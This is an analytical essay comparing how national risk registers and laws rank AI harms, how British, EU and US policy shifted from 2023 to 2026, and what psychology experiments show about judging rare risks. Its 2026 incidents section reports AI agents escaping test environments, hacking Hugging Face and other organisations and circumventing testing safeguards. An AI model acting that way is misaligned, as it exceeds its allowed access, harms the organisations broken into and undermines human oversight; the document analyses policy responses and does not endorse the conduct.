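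The listing is not enough to support the paper's inference that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. Chinascope's *The CCP Published "National Emergency Response Plan for Sudden Incidents"* gives the plan's main categories of emergency as natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and social security incidents, which include crime and terrorism. AI is not a main category, and "AI security" could cover anything from a data leak to a runaway system. The paper also sets a low threshold for catastrophe, at roughly dozens of deaths. An event that killed 50 people would meet it, but would score only 3 out of 5 on the British impact scale on deaths alone.

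A more detailed document from the same year gives a better idea of what Chinese officials have in mind. Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025) records that TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, adopted an emergency-response guide for generative AI services on 15 September 2025. The guide is for companies that provide such services and for other organisations that handle incidents. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including prohibited content, data leaks and cyber attacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

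Companies grade each incident from level 4 (general) to level 1 (especially major). The newsletter AI Safety in China explains that the grade depends on how important the affected services and data are, how much business is lost and how much harm society suffers. It gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of level 2. Both are extreme forms of present harms. Companies can use the scale without estimating probabilities because it measures the damage from an incident that has already begun, but it can't be used to decide how much to spend on preventing an incident that has never occurred.

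Loss of control features much more prominently in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 released in the same month. The framework is guidance with no legal force of its own, and it grades risks by where people use a system, how capable the system is and how widely it has spread. Version 1.0, from 2024, had already described AI that might copy itself and compete with humans for control. The new version makes preventing loss of control part of a governing principle, a change that China Daily calls significant.

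China Daily also quotes Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who thinks the aim has shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang wrote this in a commentary on the regulator's website, so it is a sympathetic interpretation. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) reach a similar view from outside, finding growing concern in the framework about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

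China's documents therefore mention loss of control more openly than Britain's public register does, but they do not show that officials rank it above present harms. The framework names it as a principle, while the guide that companies would use in an emergency deals mostly with content, data and cyber attacks. This could be because officials think those incidents matter more, or because they happen often and companies know how to respond to them.

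### The European Union: a ranking in law

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 turns a ranking of AI risks into legal duties. It uses the standard definition of risk, the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody calculates this for each system. Legislators sorted the systems in advance, using two different tests.

One test is what a system is used for. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, which means treating people worse because of a score based on their behaviour or personality. It classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Providers of systems for these uses must manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. This part of the law deals largely with present harms, above all biased or unexplained decisions about individuals.

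The other test is how capable a general-purpose model is, regardless of its use. A model has "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this if training the model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

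Loss of control belongs to this second track. The Act's preamble lists unintended problems of control among the risks that deserve attention, along with chemical and biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The code of practice that helps companies comply goes further and requires developers who sign it to always assess the risks of loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

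With two tracks, each with its own trigger and duties, the legislators never had to decide whether a biased hiring tool is worse than a small chance of catastrophe. This is an advantage over a single matrix, where one score has to cover both. It also doesn't require a probability, since a regulator can check how much computation went into a model without knowing how likely the model is to escape.

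The fines come closest to an overall ranking. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3%, and the same maximum applies to developers of general-purpose models. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits would be €700 million for running a banned social-scoring system and €300 million for failing to assess loss of control.

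Lawmakers set fines to deter companies, and a ban is easier to state and enforce than a duty to assess an uncertain risk. The higher fine for social scoring therefore does not mean that the EU considers it more than twice as bad as a catastrophe. But the fines do show that the law gives catastrophic risk no special weight over present harms.

The Act also cannot replace a general risk register, because it compares AI systems only with each other. In its 2025 Preparedness Union Strategy, the European Commission promised a comprehensive assessment of the risks and threats facing the whole Union, which could compare AI with floods and war.

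### Switzerland and Norway

Two well-developed European risk registers include cyber attacks but have no separate entry for AI or for loss of control. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection analysed 44 hazards in the 2020 edition of its national risk analysis, and the Norwegian Directorate for Civil Protection published a set of detailed crisis scenarios in 2019. Both documents predate the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, so the omission is weak evidence of what Swiss or Norwegian officials think now.

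Other countries' risk assessments are more informative for their methods than for their lists of risks. The Swiss convert every kind of damage into francs, including deaths and loss of confidence in the state. This would let officials compare AI-enabled fraud with a lethal disaster on one scale, although someone has to choose a monetary value for each death. For deliberate attacks, the Swiss judge plausibility instead of estimating frequency, and plot the results on a separate diagram. Loss of control over AI would be as hard to classify in the Swiss system as it is in Britain's.

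Norwegian analysts assess how likely and how damaging each scenario is, and how certain they are about it. This approach would suit AI well because officials could record a best guess for loss of control and state that it rests on very little evidence, instead of leaving the entry blank. RAND's researchers rated the quality of their evidence in a similar way, but for AI they had no estimate to go with the rating.

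### How the assumptions change the order

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, researchers in New Zealand, argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2023 that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks and rarely justify the assumptions behind their rankings. Using a demonstration set of risks, they showed that the results depend on the time horizon, the discount rate (how much less a future harm counts than a present one), the choice of scenario and the rule for turning scores into decisions.

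In the earlier worked example, the ranking can depend on the time horizon. Suppose that the chance of event B is 0.01% over the next five years but 1% over the following 25, because AI systems become more capable. Over five years, harm A still ranks first, with 500 expected deaths against 100 for B. Over the 30 years in the American statute, B ranks first, with about 10,100 expected deaths against 3,000 for A.

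Discounting affects the ranking much less than the choice of time horizon does. If officials discount future deaths by 5% a year and spread B's later risk evenly, the 30-year totals fall to about 1,540 for A and 4,500 for B, so B still ranks first by a wide margin. In this example, a civil servant who chooses the five-year horizon determines the ranking before anyone estimates a probability.

Boyd and Wilson also tested whether the largest risks would matter under cautious assumptions. They counted only people alive at the time, applied substantial discount rates and used simple measures of probability and impact. Even then, they found catastrophic risks far more important than their absence from national registers would suggest. The result is less decisive for loss of control, because the calculation still lacks a defensible probability.

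They propose involving experts and the public in choosing the assumptions before officials rank any risks. Publishing the time horizon and the scenario would at least let outsiders recalculate the result. It is unclear whether public discussion would move AI up or down the ranking.

### Secret versions and real budgets

Public documents can mislead readers about what a government believes. Willis and colleagues used only unclassified literature, and the American intelligence agencies keep much of what they know out of their public assessment. China's published plan does not describe how its ministries would privately divide the work on an AI emergency. If a risk is missing from a document, officials may never have considered it, may have dismissed it, or may consider it too sensitive to discuss.

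Ranking a risk in an official document also does not necessarily affect spending. The sections of the U.S. Code that require the catastrophic risk assessment and the report to Congress provide no funds for acting on the results, and RAND's findings do not bind the department that paid for them. The European law does force spending, but by companies rather than governments.

Even when a risk has both a high rank and a large budget, the budget may have led to the high rank. A department that already runs a programme on cyber attacks has staff who can write a good entry about them, while a risk that no department is responsible for may have no one to write its entry. The table below therefore compares what governments have written, not what they have funded.

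| Document | Who ranks | Scale and horizon | Place of AI | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: RAND assessment, 2024 | Researchers, for Homeland Security and FEMA | Four kinds of consequence, no probability for AI; 30 years | One of six dangers, mainly an amplifier of others | Named; "no compelling evidence" for the next 30 years |
| United States: threat assessment, 2026 | Intelligence agencies | Narrative; published yearly | A theme in combat and economic competition | Not among the points Defense One reports |
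| China: emergency plan, 2025 | Communist Party leadership and State Council | List of emergencies; no stated horizon | Listed beside earthquakes and epidemics | Covered at most by "AI security" |
| China: Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Standards committee | Use, capability and spread; no fixed horizon | A hazard of its own | Named in a governing principle |
| European Union: AI Act, 2024 | Legislators | Legal classes, by use or by capability; no horizon | The subject of the law | In the preamble and the code of practice |
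| Switzerland: risk analysis, 2020 | Civil protection office | Damage in francs, against frequency or plausibility | No entry | No entry |
| Norway: crisis scenarios, 2019 | Civil protection directorate | Likelihood, consequences and certainty | No entry | No entry |

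## Observed decisions: what governments funded, legislated and dropped

Governments can easily add a danger to a risk register, but hiring people to study it or passing a law that powerful companies dislike is much harder, so these decisions are usually better evidence of what ministers care about. Between 2023 and late 2026, governments' decisions shifted more often between favouring caution and favouring economic growth than between prioritising present harms and prioritising catastrophe.

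### 2023: a summit and an institute

In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how quickly the mood changed that spring. A prominent open letter called for a pause in training more powerful models, and by late May OpenAI's chief executive was warning of human extinction. Ministers had already committed the money when the National Risk Register, published that August, gave AI no score.

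On 1 and 2 November the government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the House of Lords Library, the countries attending signed a declaration that covered both deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". During the summit ministers launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce and was set up to test advanced models.

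The institute was initially meant to address both kinds of harm, since the government also pledged in 2023 that it would study bias and misinformation. The G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers the same year that also covered both. Under the code, the G7 asked companies to respect intellectual property, test for biological threats and check whether models could replicate themselves.

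In early 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that fears of AI threatening human existence were exaggerated, ITPro reported in *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The committee thought the government had its priorities wrong. It ranked cyber attacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation first.

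The committee's case was partly about probability and partly economic. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, spoke of "far-off and improbable risks". She also feared that Britain would miss an "AI goldrush", and that some technology firms' predictions of an apocalypse would lead to rules that shut out open-source developers and smaller rivals. Her worry about capture by large firms can be justified even if the danger is real, since a company may profit from a true warning.

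In May 2024 the government reaffirmed its commitments on safety in a declaration it signed at a second summit, in Seoul. Labour then won the July election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and repeated the promise in the King's Speech. By December 2025 ministers had published no such bill, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told MPs that she was considering specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill".

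### 2025: the turn towards growth and security

The AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 was largely about economic opportunity. Britain and the United States refused to sign its closing statement. The House of Lords Library describes the statement as focused mainly on inclusivity and sustainability, so the refusal is poor evidence that either government had lost interest in catastrophic AI risks.

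Days later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, officially to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications". The institute announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kraus treats the change as part of a general retreat from AI safety. That seems only half right for Britain, because the institute dropped work on a present harm but kept its work on dangerous capabilities, including teams on the alignment and control of AI systems. If anything, the decision raised the priority of catastrophic risks relative to present harms.

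The American change went further than the British renaming months earlier. The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is a trade objective that prioritises neither catastrophic risks nor present harms.

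At their 2025 summit in Canada, G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety". The risks it covers are strain on power grids and the exclusion of some people from the technology. Kraus notes that it omits both deepfake fraud, a present harm, and AI-assisted biological threats, a potential catastrophe. Counting words is a crude method, especially for a statement announced as being about prosperity, but the two omissions suggest that the leaders were not choosing between present harms and catastrophic risks.

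Kraus's evidence shows that economic strategy was pulling governments away from AI regulation before Donald Trump's election, although he gives the election a lot of weight as an explanation. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023, a year before Trump won, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules. Between the proposal and the reversal, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that compliance costs could kill the company. Trump's election then gave governments a further reason to move away from regulation.

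### Laws that name the harm

Statutes are easier to classify than summit statements because legislators have to define what they are regulating. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks. It defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act covers developers of similar models and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

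Illinois, by contrast, addressed a present harm by extending an existing civil rights law. An amendment to its Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

The European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, as planned. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to begin the same day, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives these dates.

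The delay is weak evidence that legislators put catastrophe first, because the same amendment sped up action on one present harm while delaying action on others. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 as a way to reduce burdens on business. Earlier that year, it withdrew a separate directive on AI liability that would have helped people harmed by AI claim compensation. The EU delayed or dropped protections that needed a slow, costly system of compliance, but passed an outright ban on material that almost everyone finds repellent.

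### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta then revealed that their models had also hacked other organisations during tests. It also reports that on 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and that several heads of AI companies called for slower development a few days later.

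Twenty-two political leaders responded on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The call cites recent cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". It asks companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asks members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the call is not binding and does not specify what level of capability should trigger intervention. The call deals almost entirely with severe risks.

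Britain, France, China and the United States did not sign. Trump had just vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Even so, Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials had discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns on 20 September, and that Washington announced one after Trump met Xi Jinping that week.

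On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord mainly concerns the most capable systems. The administration, which opposed regulation, thus responded to the same events without regulating.

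In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a British government still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, AI minister Narayan (2026) spoke of crossing into "the age of super intelligence", but he listed "new social harms" first among the government's duties and took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images without consent.

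In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then reversed the emphasis of the Lords' 2024 report. It cited agents that had broken out of tests and accessed government systems, and listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. One is that the AI Security Institute depends on companies letting it see their models. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the MPs want a separate regulator with legal power to pause risky training, stop a model's release and suspend a service.

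Like the Lords two years earlier, the MPs were interested in growth, but the Lords had treated it as a reason to worry less about extreme risks. The MPs argue that people and firms will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that adoption could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Their proposals on liability, redress and digital rights would also help people suffering present harms, but ministers do not have to accept any of them.

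In late November a cyber attack forced Department for Work and Pensions services offline. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, who read parts of the letter to senior MPs the next day. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. It also said there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

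Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also announced a review of every department's cyber defences and plans for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles for the compact: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI away from "bad actors".

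### Where the British money went

Britain published unusually specific figures in October 2026. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives these amounts:

| Purpose | New money | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI biosecurity: a laboratory, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million | Mainly catastrophic, though useful in ordinary outbreaks |
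| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Mainly catastrophic |
| Centre to find cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | Both |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Both |
| Research on how AI will change jobs | £10 million a year | Present and near-term |

The four security items total £415 million, and the two that deal mainly with severe risks account for more than two-thirds of that. None of the four is specifically for fraud or biased decisions. The jobs research figure is annual while the others are totals, so they are not directly comparable. But if the government spread the institute's £120 million over four years, it would spend £30 million a year, three times the jobs research figure.

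A budget for new institutions will tend to overstate the priority of harms that no existing institution handles. Police forces and regulators already spend money on fraud and discrimination without labelling it as AI spending, and the larger costs of job losses would appear in spending on benefits and training. Testing advanced models also requires expensive specialists and computers, while a team of economists is cheap. Spending on new institutions therefore does not show that ministers think catastrophe is three times as important as unemployment.

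Narayan counts "over a hundred" technical experts at the institute, a substantial number for a government testing body. The group survived a change of government, a new name and the less supportive politics of 2025. In January 2025, a month before the renaming, the government had agreed to keep supporting and expanding the institute.

Britain has so far passed criminal law against abusive images but handled catastrophic risks through spending, testing and voluntary agreements with companies. As with the EU's fines, part of the reason may be that a ban on abusive images is easier to write. Without a law on catastrophic risks, the institute has no power to stop a release even if it finds a dangerous flaw.

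### Two theories of sudden policy change

Political scientists have studied for decades why governments ignore a problem for years and then act quickly. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is the standard work on focusing events. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time.

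In Birkland's account, an event helps produce policy by drawing attention to a problem, which weakens the groups that want to keep things as they are and helps those who already have a proposal. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, and passed the Oil Pollution Act within 18 months of it. Where no organised group has a proposal ready, attention tends to fade.

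In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), which covers a longer period, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that policy usually changes little because a small circle of specialists and officials controls each subject and shares a favourable picture of it. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest alone. When the picture changes, opponents take the issue to other institutions, attention grows, and policy can shift dramatically before it settles again. This happened to American nuclear power as its public image changed from cheap energy to danger.

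A disaster can start such a shift, but so can an election, new information or a campaign. The two theories are therefore compatible. Baumgartner and Jones would expect some large changes without a focusing event, and Birkland would expect some focusing events to change nothing.

Biased decisions rarely produce a focusing event that could affect how governments rank AI harms, because they accumulate case by case and there is no obvious day on which everyone hears about them. Catastrophic risks don't produce one either until something goes wrong on a small scale. The breach of Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event mostly because of what it suggested about future systems. Psychologists also explain why such vivid cases weigh so heavily.

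### Incidents, elections and reports as causes

The table sets each main decision beside what came before it.

| Date | Decision | Harm addressed | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration; British institute | Both | ChatGPT; warnings from scientists and executives |
| February 2025 | British institute renamed | Catastrophe kept, bias dropped | Growth strategy; new US administration |
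| 2025 | US institute renamed; G7 statement | Less attention to both | US election; economic competition |
| September 2025 | California's Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophe | A vetoed bill; an expert report |
| January 2026 | Illinois employment rules take effect | Present | Existing civil rights law |
| July 2026 | EU delays high-risk duties | Present, mostly postponed | Concern about burdens on business |
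| August 2026 | EU powers over general-purpose models begin | Mainly catastrophe | A timetable set in 2024 |
| September 2026 | Leaders' call; White House accord; US–China channel | Mainly catastrophe | Hugging Face breach; warnings from AI companies |
| October 2026 | British Budget package | Both, more for catastrophe | Incidents; new prime minister |
| November 2026 | British Cabinet committee and cyber reviews | Both | Attack on a ministry; the institute's letter |

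Focusing-event theory does not fit Bletchley well, because ChatGPT's release, though sudden and immediately the subject of wide attention, was a successful product rather than an accident. Baumgartner and Jones's account fits better, since perceptions of AI changed within months and the subject moved from technical departments to heads of government. No incident prompted the turn of 2025 either.

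The September 2026 responses are the best evidence for Birkland's theory because the leaders cited the incidents. Timing alone would be much weaker evidence. If the world's larger governments together made an average of one notable AI decision a month, at random times, the chance of at least one in the two months after any given incident would be 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. Most incidents would therefore appear to have prompted a decision, even if none had. The leaders were also about to gather for the UN's annual meeting, which gave them a reason to publish that week.

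The breach led Finland and Norway to organise a call for mandatory tests, and Washington to sign a voluntary accord. If the breach had determined policy, these governments should have moved in much the same direction, since they all knew about it. Their existing preferences seem to have mattered more, as Birkland would predict.

Burnham's announcement of 30 November looks like a textbook focusing event. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as calling AI "largely peripheral" for him in July, and another commentator who thinks it took the attack and the letter to get his attention. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* gives this some support, reporting that he told MPs he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet.

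But much of what he announced predated the attack. The Treasury had published its main spending plans on 24 October, and Narayan had told an audience on 12 October that AI would be a central focus of Britain's G20 presidency. The new elements were the Cabinet committee, the reviews of cyber defences, the four principles and a promised amendment to a cyber security bill. The reviews and the amendment clearly respond to the attack. The proposals on human control match the letter, and an attack on a benefits ministry is little evidence of whether AI systems will escape control. The letter and the attack came within days of each other, so nobody can say what effect either would have had alone.

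Burnham also told the committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks may have surged, but some of the increase could also be in reporting, because organisations that have just heard about AI attacks are more likely to look for signs of AI and report them.

Trump's victory in 2024 helped to reduce official talk of AI risk, and the midterms of November 2026 may increase it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result does not separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of extinction. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress, can therefore cite it in support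 of almost any AI bill.

One such bill, the FRONTIER Act, predates the election. Its Democratic sponsor is reworking it to include audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. A cross-party group in the House has also formed an AI safety caucus. These are signs of attention, but neither has led to a law yet.

The clearest case of analysis leading to legislation is California. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Senate Bill 53 contains all of these. No AI disaster occurred between the veto and the signing of the new bill. Legislators had kept pressing the issue and companies found the new bill easier to accept, which also helped, but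 the law closely follows the experts' advice. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California went further in November 2026, proposing ongoing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies.

Ten decisions, or groups of decisions, are too few for a statistical test, and choosing well-known ones biases the sample towards dramatic stories. A researcher would also need to count the incidents after which governments did nothing. Baumgartner and Jones had decades of records, whereas AI policy has changed direction three times in three years and has not shown the long stability they described. Official language may have changed more than the organisations underneath it, as at Britain's institute, but one institute is weak evidence.

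Two similar warnings from the institute drew different responses. In December 2025 it published a trends report that found improvements in some of the capabilities an AI system would need to evade human control. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had raised the same possibility in October. The House of Lords scheduled a short debate, and ministers remained reluctant to introduce a general AI bill. Eleven months after the report, the institute sent a letter with a similar but stronger warning, and the prime minister took personal charge of the subject. Between the two warnings, AI agents had broken into real systems, Britain had changed prime minister and the technology had improved, any of which could explain the different response.

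## Experiments on availability and other shortcuts in judging risk

A warning issued just after a vivid incident can seem more credible than a similar one issued a year earlier. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1970s, mostly by asking students and members of the public about dangers unrelated to AI. Some of the best-known conclusions have weaker support than textbooks suggest, and few experiments have involved people who run governments.

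### The availability heuristic

Tversky and Kahneman (*Availability*, 1973) proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because people remember common things more easily than rare ones. It leads to errors when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. People think of words that begin with K much faster than words with K in third place, but all five letters are more common in third place. Of the participants, 105 chose first place for most of the letters and 47 chose third. The median estimate was that each letter appears first twice as often as third. In other versions of the task, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

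A second experiment measured recall directly. Participants heard 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Those asked to write down the names remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the other 20. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

Anyone can check these answers by counting, which isn't possible for estimates of how likely we are to lose control over AI. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge the likelihood of a one-off event by recalling similar cases or by trying to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems impossible if they can't think of a plausible story, and likely if they think of a compelling one. This part of the theory applies most directly to AI catastrophe, but none of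 the paper's ten studies tested it.

Availability could therefore push a ministry in either direction. Tversky and Kahneman cite fieldwork by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people managing flood plains treated recent floods as the upper limit of what they needed to worry about. Officials reasoning this way would plan for more fraud and more abusive images, because they have thousands of cases, and would expect a loss-of-control incident to be no worse than those of mid-2026. But Tversky and Kahneman also expected many readers to have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one, though this example appeals only to readers' own experience. A good film about runaway AI might have the same effect.

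### Judging causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues applied the idea to real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They gave 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and asked which cause in each pair was more likely. Strokes killed 85% more Americans than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

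In a separate experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 74 people to estimate how many people die from each cause in a year. The table gives some results for the group that knew in advance that car accidents killed about 50,000 people. The estimates are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few extreme answers.

| Cause | Recorded deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
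| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

People overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave different estimates for causes that were about equally common. Their estimate for tornadoes was more than five times their estimate for lightning, though the two killed similar numbers of people. They put homicide deaths at less than half the true figure, but they underestimated suicide even more, so they wrongly ranked homicide above suicide.

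The researchers suspected that news coverage contributed to the errors, since the newspapers they examined reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides. They also tried to correct the errors by explaining the likely causes to 29 people, with examples, and then asking them to improve their earlier answers. On average, 53.8% of this group gave a better answer, compared with 52.4% of a group of 27 that got no explanation. Warning a ministry's risk analysts about availability bias is therefore unlikely to help much on its own.

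The claim about the news media has not held up well. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) combined the original data with two later studies that had asked 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland about the same causes of death. The media over-represented dramatic causes in all three datasets, but people reliably overestimated them only in the original one. The combined data favoured the view that people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes to the same degree. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among those they knew than on deaths in the news.

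The samples are small, and Pachur compared the order of the causes rather than the estimates, which can hide smaller errors. Even so, it is no longer safe to assume that heavy coverage of a danger makes people overestimate it. If officials also judge risks by what has happened to people they know, they will tend to put present harms first regardless of news coverage, because many know a victim of online fraud and none knows a victim of an AI catastrophe.

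### Large numbers and small probabilities

To rank risks by expected loss, a person has to respond to both the size of a disaster and its probability, and people seem to do both badly.

In a 1993 American study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups read that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. On average they offered $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the amount by 10%. But the participants knew that all three numbers were at most about 2% of the bird population. They may have responded to that share, or offered what they thought a good cause deserved. Officials who reacted to deaths in the same way would treat an event that killed a million people as only slightly worse than one that killed 10,000.

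In *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985) asked what leads people to protect themselves against severe losses from rare hazards, and discussed experiments on insurance. In a 1977 experiment by the same three researchers and others, participants could insure themselves against drawing a losing ball from an urn. The rarer the loss, the larger it was, so the expected loss stayed the same. People who dislike risk should prefer to insure against the rare, large loss, but participants more often insured against the frequent, small one. The researchers explained this by saying that people do not worry about a loss if its probability is below some threshold.

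Fear can have the opposite effect. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee reported in 2001 that people would pay a median of $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this insensitivity to the probability of a shock "probability neglect". An official who finds an AI catastrophe abstract could therefore ignore it, while one who finds it frightening could give it far too much weight. Neither would be likely to react to a rise in the probability of event B from 0.01% to 0.1%, which changed the ranking in the earlier worked example.

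### Vivid stories and unprecedented disasters

Some AI researchers suspect that good storytelling distorts priorities. One participant in the interview study *Expert views about missing AI narratives* remarked that vivid thought experiments about superintelligence make the subject easy to talk about, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

Stories can also bring less dramatic harms to mind. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants read stories about medical AI before naming possible harms, and others also discussed the stories. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types. The control group's answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about five types. The figure was nearly eight for people who only read stories and 13 for those who also discussed them. Cultural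 and political harms came up only in the discussion group. The experiment measured which harms people thought of, not how likely they considered them, so it supports using stories to list risks more than to rank them.

There is also evidence that messages about extinction persuade people poorly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think people avoid thinking about death and have no personal experience to connect with human extinction. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. If they are right, a dramatic event is not necessarily an available one, and people may find it much easier to imagine losing their job than the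 end of civilisation.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in 1999 how a whole society can come to overrate a danger. In an availability cascade, somebody expresses a fear, which makes the danger easier for others to think of and so more plausible. Some people repeat the fear because they take other people's concern as evidence, and others because they don't want to seem callous or ignorant. Each repetition makes the danger easier for the next person to think of. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, companies or officials who start this process deliberately. They wanted governments to protect regulators from surges of public fear with peer review and cost-benefit analysis.

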